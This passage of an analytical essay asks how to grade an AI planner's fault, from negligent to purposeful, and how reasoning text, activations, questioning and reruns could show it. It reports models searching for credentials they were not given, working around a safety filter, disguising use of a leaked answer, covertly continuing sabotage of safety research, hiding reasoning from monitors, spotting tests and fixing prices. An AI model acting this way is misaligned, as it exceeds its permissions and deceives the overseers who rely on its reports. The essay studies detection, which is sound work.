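| Negligent | At most 0.001 | 0.078 | No intent to lose the records | Loss not intended | 0.08 |
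| Reckless | 0.078 | 0.078 | No intent to lose the records | Loss not intended | 0.08 |
| Knowing | 0.988 | 0.078 | Oblique intent | Loss not intended | 0.08 |
| Purposeful | 0.078 | 0.078 | Direct intent | Loss intended | 0.08 |

The quotient is the same in every row because it depends on the real probabilities and the planner's actions, which are the same for all four planners. It cannot detect a saboteur that accepts a small chance of success. If the real chance of loss were 0.99, the quotient would be 0.99 in every row, including the row for the planner that did not foresee the danger. Cano Córdoba and colleagues recognise that their method has no access to the agent's beliefs, so they claim only that it provides incomplete evidence of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a later account of the quotient, likewise warns that a high value at a single state may have other explanations.

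To tell all four planners apart, an engineer needs the planner's own estimate, a competent estimate to compare with it, and a test of what the planner is aiming for. Each of these can be hard to obtain or even to define.

### Planners that make no explicit prediction

The planner's own estimate may not exist in a form an engineer could look up. Model-free learners are the clearest case, because they learn what to do without explicitly predicting the results. Ashton suggests that even these systems plan implicitly, because the reward expected in later states influences their earlier actions.

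*General agents contain world models* (2025) goes further. It proves that an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment if it can achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals, some taking several steps, while staying within a fixed margin of the best possible performance. An algorithm can recover an approximation of that model from the agent's choices. The approximation improves as the agent performs better or can handle more complex goals.

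This makes it harder to argue that a capable, general planner had no predictions to examine. But a narrow planner trained only to move databases might not meet the conditions of the proof, and the recovered model might be too rough to distinguish a 0.001 chance from a 0.08 chance. Predictions implicit in a policy also may not amount to awareness of a risk. A tennis player, for example, may adjust her strokes to how the ball will bounce without ever thinking about it.

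A planner's choices can also leave unclear whether its estimate or its values are wrong. Suppose a planner runs the check when it costs less than $2,000 and skips it when it costs more. It may value the records at the full $2,000,000 but believe that the check lowers the chance of loss by only 0.001, or it may know that the check lowers the chance by 0.078 but value the records at only about $25,600. The planner is negligent in the first case and reckless in the second, but it makes the same decision at every price. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to change the stakes without changing the risk, or find separate evidence of the estimate.

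*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal article, treats a system's ability to model its environment and estimate likely outcomes before acting as evidence about knowledge and foreseeability. It calls what a language model has absorbed from its training data "embedded knowledge" and argues that developers should be charged with knowing the risks reflected there. That may be a sensible rule for developers, but using it to define what a planner knows would leave almost no room for negligence. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably processed thousands of warnings about untested backups, so it would count as knowing that risk. The rule that a system knows whatever text someone feeds into it has the same problem.

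### Is the harm a means or a side effect?

Whether a planner counts as aiming at an outcome depends on how finely the model separates outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Pulling a lever sends it round a loop, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches the five. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, whoever pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If it has only a variable for his death, which stops the trolley, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable if the person can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

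A similar problem could arise at the hospital if the copying program keeps stalling on a folder of old scans and the planner deletes the folder so that the move can finish. In a model with the single variable "the scans are gone", their loss is a means of finishing the move, and so intended. If the model instead separates "the scans are no longer in the queue" from "no copy of the scans exists", only the first is intended and the second is a side effect, even if the planner was sure that it would follow.

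The choice of variables should not determine the grade by itself. As with the two administrators who wiped the server, it helps to ask whether the planner would destroy another copy. A planner that only wanted to clear the queue would not, which supports using two variables. Even with two variables, that planner would still have acted knowingly if it was practically certain that no other copy existed.

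The purpose we attribute to a planner also depends on which alternative we compare its action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a chosen reference set, such as doing nothing or doing what others expect. If the alternative is to leave the records where they are, the gambling planner skips the check to complete the move. If the alternative is to move them with the check, it skips the check to save time. Both descriptions are true, but only the second is about the decision that put the records at risk.

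### Estimates that change with the question

Suppose a planner gives 0.08 when asked for the chance that the records will be lost, 0.02 when asked how likely a loss is, and 0.004 when asked to estimate the probability. (These answers are invented too.) The check is worth running if it lowers the chance of loss by more than 0.006, so the planner looks reckless by the first two answers and reasonable by the third.

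*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter a model's output by a large margin. Averaging the answers across wordings may help if they scatter around a stable value. To separate such scatter from lasting inconsistency, *Latent Coherence* (2026) asks for the same probabilities in three wordings and measures how far the answers break the rule that an event's overall chance must equal the weighted average of its chances in each possible case. Errors that change direction with the wording are noise. If the errors persist under every wording, the model's judgments are inconsistent and averaging won't fix them.

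*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found inconsistency of the second kind by searching for sets of bets that would make money from contradictions in a model's forecasts of next-day asset returns. The contradictions varied with the prompt and the way of asking, even for the same events. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, they did not seem to come mainly from randomness in its responses.

The grades are coarse enough that some of this disagreement doesn't matter. Answers of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.15 differ by a factor of five, but all are well above 0.006 and well below practical certainty, so all indicate recklessness. The method fails when the answers fall on both sides of a boundary, and the engineer should then report that the grade is undecided.

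Even a stable risk estimate may not be the one that guided the planner's choice. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) used pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether a policy allowed or blocked an action. The researchers swapped the model's internal state just before it gave its safety judgment and measured how this changed the model's preferred next action. Most swaps had an effect close to zero, though in one set the ten swaps that reversed the stated judgment also shifted the preferred action. A planner might therefore state a 0.08 risk that had little influence on its plan. Recklessness requires the planner to go ahead despite the risk, which is hard to claim if the estimate played no part in the decision.

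Mentioning an outcome in the prompt to hold it fixed can also change the model's aim. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did so. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Under the behavioural definition, this suggests that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he already had the knowledge. The more natural explanation is that GPT-4 learned from the extra sentence what the instructions were for, or that the sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

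### Planners made of several models

A planner may consist of several models that pass work to one another. In the hospital case, one model might find the six-week gap in the log, another might schedule the old server to be wiped, and a third might detect that the new copy is damaged. Together they have enough information to predict the loss, but none of them makes that prediction.

*Operational Agency* cites a 1987 American ruling on corporate crime that treats the combined knowledge of a company's separate parts as the company's knowledge. Under this rule, the planner would count as aware of the danger. The rule prevents an organisation from escaping liability by dividing information among its parts, but it can describe a state of mind that never occurred. If the log reader could not pass on what it detected, nothing in the planner weighed the risk against the deadline. The planner would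 then be better described as negligent, provided a competent design would have brought the facts together. If the log reader reported the gap and the scheduler went ahead anyway, recklessness becomes plausible.

Blame can similarly disappear when an outcome depends on several agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. Each justifiably expects the others to overfish, so changing his own behaviour would make little difference, and his blameworthiness is low. Suppose the hospital's planner runs the check only if at least two of its three models request it, and none does. If each model predicts with certainty that the others won't request the check, its request would change nothing, and its blameworthiness is zero. Treated as a single agent, the three have a blameworthiness of 0.078, because together they could have run the check. The group's figure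 is more useful for repairing the planner, since the fault may lie in the rule that requires two requests.

The organisation that runs such a system can have its own grade of fault. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes definitions for companies that rely on AI pipelines, which are chains of processing steps that supply them with information. Each pipeline has a certificate with a cautious lower estimate of its reliability. A company is reckless if it runs a pipeline on important information even though the certified reliability is far below the required standard. It is willfully blind if it deliberately avoids a reliable pipeline that would reveal the truth, and negligent if its failure to take care is systemic. These definitions don't depend on what any model believed. A hospital that let the planner wipe servers after seeing a certificate showing a high error rate could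 be reckless, even if every model inside the planner had merely overlooked the backup.

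## What evidence would place a planner at each grade?

An engineer can show that a planner fell short of a standard of care without knowing how it chose its plan. She needs only the plan, the information the planner had and a standard to judge the plan against. A serious enough shortfall shows that the planner was at least negligent, because proof of a higher grade of fault also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Showing that it was only negligent is much harder, because she must also rule out the possibility that it identified the risk.

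### Whose care is the standard?

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains that reasonable care in personal injury law depends on how people and businesses ought to behave. A grocery store, for example, has to clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and averaging the cleanup times of a hundred stores is not enough to determine what that time is. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, makes the same point about drivers. A reasonable driver doesn't text at the wheel, even though the average driver may occasionally do so. Leaving out backup checks could therefore be unreasonable for an AI planner even if most planners left them out.

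Rane wants developers to build and test models against the standard that courts apply to people, which makes little allowance for personal shortcomings. In an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack did catch fire, and the fire spread and burned down the neighbour's property. The man argued that he was not intelligent enough to have seen the danger, but the court made him pay. His answer to the warnings sounds reckless under the Model Penal Code, but the neighbour only had to prove negligence. Rane concludes that a reputation for erratic behaviour doesn't excuse an AI model or the people who run it.

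The planner doesn't have to foresee exactly how the harm will happen, either. In an American case that Rane recounts, a company had a worker clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat with gasoline-soaked fur ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because gasoline near a flame is an obvious way to cause an explosion, even though nobody could have predicted the rat. A planner that doesn't check a backup is in much the same position if the backup turns out to be bad for a reason nobody could have predicted.

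The hospital could compare its planner with a careful human administrator, who would have tested the backup. This is easy to apply, but it excuses too much when a machine can do things that people can't. A planner that can read a million log entries in minutes has little excuse for ignoring them, even though no administrator could read them all before Friday evening. The comparison also depends on which human the engineer has in mind. Rane warns that a system built in the United States to spot poachers in African parks may not distinguish them from farmers protecting their livestock.

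A planner could be judged against its peers, as American agency law judges people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a rule that agents must show the care "normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", taking account of any special skills. Under a similar rule for AI, a planner built for hospital databases would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. The paper warns that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies that might build them less safely. That is a serious objection to using the rule to assign liability, but it hardly matters to an engineer who is only deciding what to repair.

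To apply this standard, she could give the same files, instructions and deadline to several other planners and run each one fifty times. She should not tell them that the records were lost. Courts take a similar precaution when they judge a police officer's use of force from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight.

However, planners with similar training may all overlook the same danger. Learned Hand dealt with the human version of this problem in a 1932 ruling about two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. A working radio would have warned the crews. Tugs did not yet customarily carry radios, but his court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

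The engineer could also run the same planner a hundred times on the hospital's task. Suppose it includes the check in 93 plans. It was clearly able to think of the check, and H. L. A. Hart thought that people deserve blame for a lapse only if they were able to avoid it. If the planner omits the check all hundred times, the comparison gives her no grounds to call the omission a lapse or blame the planner for it, even though this is the planner that most needs repair. The runs still help her choose the repair. She could catch an occasional omission by comparing five drafts, but a planner that never includes the check needs new instructions or more training.

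| Standard | What it counts as fault | What it wrongly excuses |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable human | Omitting a precaution that a careful administrator would take | Omissions that only a machine could have avoided |
| A competent planner of the same kind | Omitting a precaution that good planners normally take when they have the same information | Omissions that all such planners make |
| The planner's other attempts | Omitting a precaution that this planner normally takes | Omissions that it makes every time |

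The competent planner seems the best standard for grading, with the careful human as a minimum. Leaving out the check looks like a gross deviation if competent planners include it in 95 runs out of 100, but may be ordinary carelessness if they include it in 60. Any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and courts can be wary of putting numbers on such standards. Rane describes a Nevada trial judge who told jurors that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed because it considered the concept inherently qualitative.

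Some proposals judge the developer's design instead of the plan. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", which a system meets if its design enforces certain norms of shared planning, for instance with gates that verify the user's constraints. *Operational Agency* treats a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Such tests may show that a vendor was careless, but they can't grade the planner, because a planner with every recommended gate might still omit the backup. They can also become a paperwork exercise, which is the complaint *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes about the European Union's AI Act, under which a regulator can confirm that testing took place without judging whether it made the system safer.

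### Missing a risk or ignoring it

Many safety assessments only need to distinguish negligence from the grades above it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the dangers of Claude Mythos Preview, excludes "honest mistakes" from the threat it considers but includes misaligned actions that raise the risk of serious harm, whether the model intends to raise it or does so as a side effect. An assessor applying this definition has to know whether the model was aware of what it was doing, but doesn't have to distinguish purpose from recklessness.

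A planner's record on similar tasks offers a first clue to its grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, states that there is no clear line between ignoring mistakes and missing them, but that ignoring them becomes the likelier explanation as models get better at spotting errors. In one test, Mythos 5 had to analyse a dataset that contained a planted flaw or that the existing code handled badly, and it identified the problem every time.

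One of these datasets had missing ages, which the code counted as zero. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user how to undo the correction. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, described them as the existing convention and mentioned that they skewed the results. Both models had noticed the problem, so if Mythos 5 said nothing about a similar flaw in a real plan, an engineer would have some reason to doubt that the model had missed it. But Anthropic warns that these tests are short and simple, and that they are less predictive of behaviour on the long tasks where such failures are most likely. A model may therefore find every flaw in a small program and still miss one in a long migration plan.

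### Reasoning text

Reasoning text can help to separate negligence from recklessness, but it provides stronger evidence when it mentions a risk than when it doesn't. Suppose a planner mentions the bad backup in 60 per cent of the runs in which it gambles on it, and in 5 per cent of the runs in which the risk plays no part in its decision. If both kinds of run are equally common, a mention makes it about 92 per cent likely that the planner gambled. Silence still leaves a 30 per cent chance that it did. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real planner.)

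Sometimes a planner acknowledges in its reasoning that its plan is illegal. Andon Labs tested Fable 5 against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a simulated vending machine business, with instructions that only the most profitable agents would continue to operate. Fable 5 was the only one to propose fixing prices. In its reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then presented the plan as "market stabilization".

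This is strong evidence that the model was aware of one circumstance, that price-fixing was illegal, but weak evidence that it expected to hurt anyone, because the model also noted in its reasoning that the customers were simulated. It still refused to commit insurance fraud in the same simulation, so recognising that the setting was artificial did not remove all its restraint. An engineer grading the episode would have to treat the illegality and the harm as separate elements.

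Reasoning text can also expose behaviour that the final output hides. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and let them continue. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 actively continued undermining the research in 14 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 1 per cent for Opus 4.8. When the transcript included reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning disagreed with its output in 69 per cent of the cases in which it continued. The institute counted this mismatch as covert behaviour. It cautions that the models might never have begun such behaviour themselves.

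How much we can infer when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a risk depends partly on how well the model can control what it writes. The institute asked models to obey restrictions on their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, while they answered difficult exam questions. Mythos 5 succeeded 64 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 78 per cent and Opus 4.8 only 30 per cent. These results show what the models can do when instructed, but not whether they would leave out a risk on their own initiative. Mythos 5's score also depended heavily on how the request was worded. In separate tests by the institute, Mythos 5 could often complete a harmful side task without writing any reasoning about it.

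Training may also make the text less reliable, because a developer who rewards particular kinds of reasoning may teach a model to write what earns the reward. Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to supervision in a small fraction of its training episodes. It concludes that Mythos 5 is probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, and about as hard as Mythos Preview or slightly easier.

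Another test gives some support to inferring that a planner was unaware of a risk if its reasoning doesn't mention it. The test uses mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known solutions, and checks whether the reasoning behind a correct answer includes one of them. Mythos 5 did about as well as other Claude models. If a planner reliably writes down the steps it needs, a missing step is stronger evidence that the planner didn't take it. But recognising that a backup might be bad doesn't take a long derivation, so a model could do it without writing anything down.

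Reasoning text may also be missing when an engineer most needs it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that an earlier version of that model was less likely to take destructive actions when it deliberated in writing first. Destructive actions will therefore tend to come from runs with little deliberation to read.

### Activation analysis

When a planner writes nothing about a risk, its developers can look for signs that it was aware of the risk in its activations, the numerical states inside the model. A sparse autoencoder separates these states into many features, and researchers name each feature after the kind of text that activates it. An activation verbaliser is a model that translates the state at one point in a text into a short description. Anthropic used both tools on earlier versions of Mythos Preview that had taken aggressive or destructive actions.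 It believes the final version takes such actions much less.

In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model had no signing credentials. When the user objected that the model had done this before, it searched for credentials nobody had given it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during the search, and the verbaliser's descriptions included "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic found signs that the model was aware its actions might be unsafe, but no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. This suggests the model was reckless about the possible harm, but leaves open whether it knew it was exceeding its permission.

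In a second episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned a workaround. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active as it wrote, but the verbaliser described the model as treating the workaround as a legitimate part of the task. Anthropic concluded that the model represented that it was getting around a check, but not that this was wrong. The features may therefore have picked up the model's knowledge of the check, and the verbaliser its belief that the workaround was allowed. These are separate elements, since someone who climbs a fence knows that it is a fence but may honestly believe that the owner has let her in.

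In the most useful case for grading, the grade changes partway through. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign of an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information activated strongly. The model submitted the leaked figure and disguised how precisely it knew it, writing in its reasoning that its answer should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model was negligent at most when it exposed the answer. It acted knowingly when it used the answer, because it knew the source, and purposefully when it disguised its precision to avoid suspicion.

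In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal states represent these actions as transgressive as it takes them. In one test, its instructions forbade direct internet access. In its reasoning, it called its next step a check on whether the network was reachable, but the verbaliser's description of its internal states was of a deliberate attempt to get past a filter.

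Activation analysis may also help distinguish a lie from an error. In another test, Mythos 5 was asked about a missing image and described it in detail. The verbaliser repeatedly described the model as fabricating, which the answer alone would not have shown, because language models often invent things without any sign that they are doing so. If the verbaliser's description is right, the model was aware that it could not see an image.

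These cases are mostly about circumstances, such as the existence of a rule or the absence of an image. Knowledge of a result requires practical certainty, and none of these analyses measured the probability the model assigned to a result. The label "risky" could fit a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of losing the records. A planner might also represent skipping a required check as a violation of the rules without expecting any harm. Activation analysis can therefore support a finding of recklessness over negligence, but it can't yet separate recklessness from knowledge where the offence depends on a result.

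The verbaliser can also invent details. Anthropic warns that its descriptions show that the model associates a situation with certain concepts, but do not by themselves establish that the model is reasoning about those concepts or acting on them. In one simulated session, Mythos 5 refused to consent to retraining and ruled out sabotage, while the verbaliser produced the phrase "weighing sabotage". That phrase may have come from the conversation's topic, resisting retraining, even if the model never considered sabotage. Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears at many points in a text.

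These tools can also fail to detect awareness. When Anthropic looked for signs that a version of Mythos 5 knew a grader would score its work, the verbaliser and a set of probes found them, but sparse autoencoders did not. The low feature activity in the leaked-answer case is therefore weaker evidence of an accident than it seems.

Anthropic also selected its examples because they were striking. For Mythos Preview, an automated system flagged training transcripts with unusually strong activity in features linked to concerning behaviour, filtered them for notable cases and passed the worst to staff. Such cases show that awareness can accompany a bad action, but not how often it does. An engineer would also want to know how active the same features are when the action is permitted, because a security specialist's request to test a program for weaknesses will probably activate the "unsafe code"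 feature too.

The names of the features can mislead too. During one training task, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes. A few selected transcripts with emotional labels can lead to the same mistakes. The grades can still be used if "awareness" means information that affects a choice, but then someone has to show that the information did affect the choice.

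A hospital could rarely do any of this itself, because it would need access to the model's internal states, which the developers of most leading models don't give to customers. It would have to rely on the vendor or the developer for evidence that might show that either one was at fault.

### Asking the planner

The easiest way to find out what a planner did is to ask it. Anthropic tested its models' honesty on tasks where the answers could easily leak, counting only episodes in which the model had seen the leaked information. When a follow-up message asked about the leak, the Claude models admitted seeing it in the vast majority of cases. They disclosed it less often when they weren't asked. Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mentioned the leak without being instructed to, and Mythos 5 failed to report it in about a quarter of episodes even when instructed.

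In some runs the instructions called using leaked information "cheating", which made every Claude model less likely to mention it in its final explanation. So an engineer would probably learn more by asking a planner what it found in the backup log than by asking whether it had recklessly ignored a warning.

The test does not measure false confessions, because it left out the episodes in which nothing had leaked. A model that agreed with every accusation would have scored well on the follow-up question. To find out how reliable a confession is, the engineer should also ask the same questions of planners that did nothing wrong.

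It is hard to establish a planner's state of mind by questioning it. Suppose the engineer asks the hospital's planner how likely the loss was, and it answers 8 per cent. The question may have prompted it to consider the risk for the first time. Its answer is useful evidence of negligence because it shows that the planner could have foreseen the risk, but it doesn't show that the planner did foresee it when it wrote the plan.

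A model's description of its own care may also be a habit from training. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of grader awareness in a version of Mythos 5 while it worked on coding tasks. The model then made fewer statements that it had followed the user's instructions, and flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls. Training had apparently encouraged such statements because graders liked them. A planner may write "I weighed the risk carefully" for the same reason. Mythos 5's answers in interviews about its own circumstances repeatedly included requests for someone to check its self-reports against its internal states, and a reviewer should make the same check on a planner where she can.

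### Running the task again with one change

Changing the conditions gives better evidence of what a planner is aiming for than any of its statements do. Suppose one of the hospital's planners wants the records gone because they contain evidence of its earlier mistakes. The engineer could tell it that an auditor already has a list of those mistakes, which removes the benefit of losing the records. She could also offer a check that still lets the move finish by Monday, or change what the planner knows about the risk. The results should differ across the four planners defined earlier, as follows.

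| Planner | Told that the chance of loss is 8% | Told that the loss is almost certain | Offered a check that meets the deadline | Loss no longer brings a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Adds the check | Adds the check | Accepts it | No change |
| Reckless | No change | Adds the check | Accepts it | No change |
| Knowing | No change | No change | Accepts it | No change |
| Purposeful | No change | No change | Declines it | Stops avoiding the check |

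By the scoring in the earlier example, skipping the check is worth 2 points to the reckless planner when the risk is 8 per cent. If the planner learns that the risk is 99 per cent, skipping is worth −89 points, so it should no longer skip the check. The knowing planner already expected the loss, so learning this should not change its plan.

One run in each condition won't be enough, because the same planner can write different plans from the same instructions. If a warning raises the share of plans that include the check from 10 to 90 per cent, twenty runs with the warning and twenty without should clearly reveal it. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent reliably, the engineer would need about 200 runs in each condition. She could manage that for a simulated server move, but probably not for a plan that takes weeks to carry out.

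Anthropic has built much of what such an experiment needs. It collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively without adequate permission, cut each record just before the destructive action, and let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulated environment. Another model scored the results. Models are more likely to repeat a destructive action when continuing a session they began, so Anthropic averaged results across sessions from several models. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have a larger impact. Anthropic stresses that such actions are rare and that it flags only 1 to 2 per cent of sessions.

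This experiment changed the model and kept the situation the same. An engineer could instead keep the model and change the situation, starting just before the planner omitted the check and adding a warning or a harmless alternative. Anthropic did something similar when it gave models impossible computer tasks, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist, and varied whether the instructions encouraged or discouraged overstepping to finish the task. Mythos 5 was more likely than some recent Claude models to work around the problem, for instance by inventing the email, but discouraging instructions still helped reduce this. That counts slightly against fabrication as a goal in its own right, because a model with that goal would have had less reason to stop.

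Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature inside the model. Anthropic tried this on the session in which Mythos Preview had searched for credentials. Weakening the feature for unsafe and risky code made the search less likely because the model didn't consider it. Strengthening the feature also made the search less likely, but the model often refused the task and called it unsafe. Changing the feature in either direction therefore affected the choice, which the feature's presence alone could not have shown. In some other sessions, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, so an engineer can't assume that strengthening such a feature will always restrain a model.

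Further experiments on destructive actions provide evidence about purpose. Strengthening patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed led the model to deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration, paranoia or a cautious personality had the opposite effect. If damage were the model's purpose, more deliberation would be unlikely to prevent it. The results therefore look more like haste than purpose on average, although a few cases could still have been purposeful.

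Changing what a planner knows can also change what it thinks the user wants. A user who warns that the backup may be bad seems to be asking for a check, so a reckless planner might add one out of obedience and look merely negligent. The engineer could reduce this problem by putting the same information in the log instead of the instructions. Trained habits cause a different error, because a planner acting from habit might ignore every change in the table without wanting or expecting any harm. Anthropic traced some bad behaviour to training data that had reinforced very similar actions.

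The planner may also recognise that it is in a test. In an AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 correctly distinguished real transcripts from synthetic copies 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview recognised an evaluation in 7.6 per cent of its turns in simulated audits, and most of these signs appeared only in its internal states. In records of real internal coding work, the figure was about 0.3 per cent. A saboteur that recognises the test could accept the harmless check, so the engineer should give more weight to a refusal than to an acceptance.

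### The evidence for each grade

The table assumes that the engineer has the planner's logs and can rerun the task, and that the developer will analyse the planner's activations. Showing willful blindness also requires the earlier test that varies only the duty to report what a check finds.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Main confounder | Feasibility in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Competent planners with the same information take the precaution, and this planner adds it after a warning | The planner saw the risk but left no trace of it | Good for showing at least negligence, fair for ruling out awareness |
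| Recklessness | Reasoning text or activations represent the risk before the act, and changing that representation changes the choice | The model associates the situation with danger, but this plays no part in its decision | Fair when the text states the risk, experimental when only activations do |
| Willful blindness | The planner strongly suspects a problem, and avoids a check more often when it must report the result | Training taught it to react to any mention of a duty | Experimental |
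| Knowledge | For a circumstance, signs of awareness. For a result, an estimate close to certainty and no change of plan when told that the harm will follow | A mistaken belief that it has permission or that the setting is not real | Fair for circumstances, poor for results |
| Purpose | The planner declines a harmless route to its stated goal, or changes its plan when the harm stops being useful | It recognises the test, or acts from habit | Fair for short tasks that are cheap to repeat, poor for long or rare ones |

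## How reliably do people tell the grades apart?

Two investigators could read the same log, agree on what the planner wrote and did, and still grade its fault differently. If that happened often, a hospital reading the grade would learn more about the investigator than about the planner. Studies of how well members of the public sort human wrongdoers into the Model Penal Code's grades have had mixed results.

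### Five versions of the same accident

In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) used 150 three-sentence stories, in thirty sets of five, about a man called John who causes some harm. The harms range from coffee on junk mail to death. In one set, John drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he leaves the planks there because he wants to start his carpentry, although he is aware of a substantial risk that someone will be hurt. The other four versions change only the middle sentence, to make him purposeful, knowing, negligent or blameless.

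Nine criminal law professors sorted 84 per cent of the stories as intended, so the wording was fairly clear to experts. The experiments themselves used 1,326 Americans, nearly all of whom did tasks where each person read only one version of any story. In the sorting task, 201 people had the definitions in front of them and chose the one that fitted John's state of mind. Someone guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

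In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) repeated the task on 96 new people with simpler definitions.

| John's state of mind | Correct in 2011 | Most common mistake in 2011 | Correct with simpler definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | Knowing (14%) | 81% |
| Knowing | 50% | Reckless (30%) | 53% |
| Reckless | 40% | Knowing (42%) | 47% |
| Negligent | 48% | Reckless (31%) | 63% |
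| Blameless | 88% | Negligent (8%) | 78% |

People were good at identifying the grades at both ends of the scale but did poorly with the middle ones. In 2011, when John acted recklessly, slightly more of them called him knowing than reckless.

Two people can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement differs from accuracy. The 2011 answers imply that two people reading the same reckless story would choose the same grade only about 35 per cent of the time, or somewhat more often if some stories were clearer than others. For a purposeful story the figure is about 63 per cent.

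Other participants rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. They always rated the purposeful John above the negligent one, and the negligent one above the blameless one. The ratings for the knowing and reckless Johns repeatedly switched order. They differed significantly in only six of the thirty sets, and in one of those the reckless John received the harsher rating. Giving people the definitions made no real difference. In the 2014 experiment, the average ratings were 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness, 3.4 for negligence and 1.4 for no fault.

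Telling knowing from reckless matters a great deal in a homicide trial. Shen and colleagues cite Colorado, where at the time a knowing killing usually meant at least sixteen years in prison and a reckless one meant two to six years, or even probation.

### How much does the wording help?

Perhaps people would punish the knowing John more if they could tell him from the reckless one, or perhaps they can tell the difference but don't think it matters. Ginther and colleagues tried to find out which by improving the wording.

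The researchers first revised the definitions. They cut "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness because it might have suggested that a knowing person doesn't disregard anything. They also cut "unjustified" from the definitions of recklessness and negligence, because John had no good excuse in any of the stories where he was at fault. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points for recklessness and 15 for negligence, but fell by 10 points for the blameless stories, as people became more likely to call an innocent accident negligent. The new definitions may not account for all of these changes, because nearly two-thirds of the participants in the 2014 experiments were under 35, compared with about one in six in 2011.

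Rewording the stories helped more. On nine sets that earlier participants had found relatively easy, average accuracy for recklessness rose from about 45 to 59 per cent. When John decided to act despite realising that harm was "very likely", 42 per cent of people correctly called him reckless, compared with 70 per cent when he realised there was "some risk". Judges can't do much with this result, because they can reword jury instructions but not the evidence. But it suggests that people confuse recklessness with knowledge mostly when the risk is high. A planner that put the chance of losing the records at 8 per cent should therefore be easier to grade than one that put it at 70 per cent.

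People sometimes wrongly call a harm intentional even when the person who caused it thought the risk was small. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley in which an employer sends a worker to do a repair and the worker is electrocuted. When the employer had thought there was only a 3 per cent chance of injury, 35 per cent of participants still said he had acted intentionally.

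Even when people recognised recklessness more often, they still punished it about as much as knowledge. Ginther and colleagues conclude that people can see the distinction under the right conditions but typically don't think it affects how much someone is to blame. This supports only part of Alexander and Ferzan's case for a single kind of fault, because these participants clearly treated purpose as worse.

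In the early 1990s, however, Robinson and Darley found that people assigned more liability to knowing offenders than to reckless ones. Their participants read all the versions of a story together, which made the differences obvious. Shen and colleagues correctly object that jurors never see a case this way. But an incident investigator could keep a file of one or two example cases for each grade and ask which of them a new incident most resembles.

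People may also find the line easier to draw for facts than for results. All the stories about John concern a future harm. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reports six exploratory studies of what people think a defendant knew about an existing fact. With little or no training, participants applied the grades largely as the Code assumes, though they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge. So investigators may find it easier to agree on whether a planner knew that the backup log had a gap than on whether it knew the records would be lost.

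### Looking for the line in the brain

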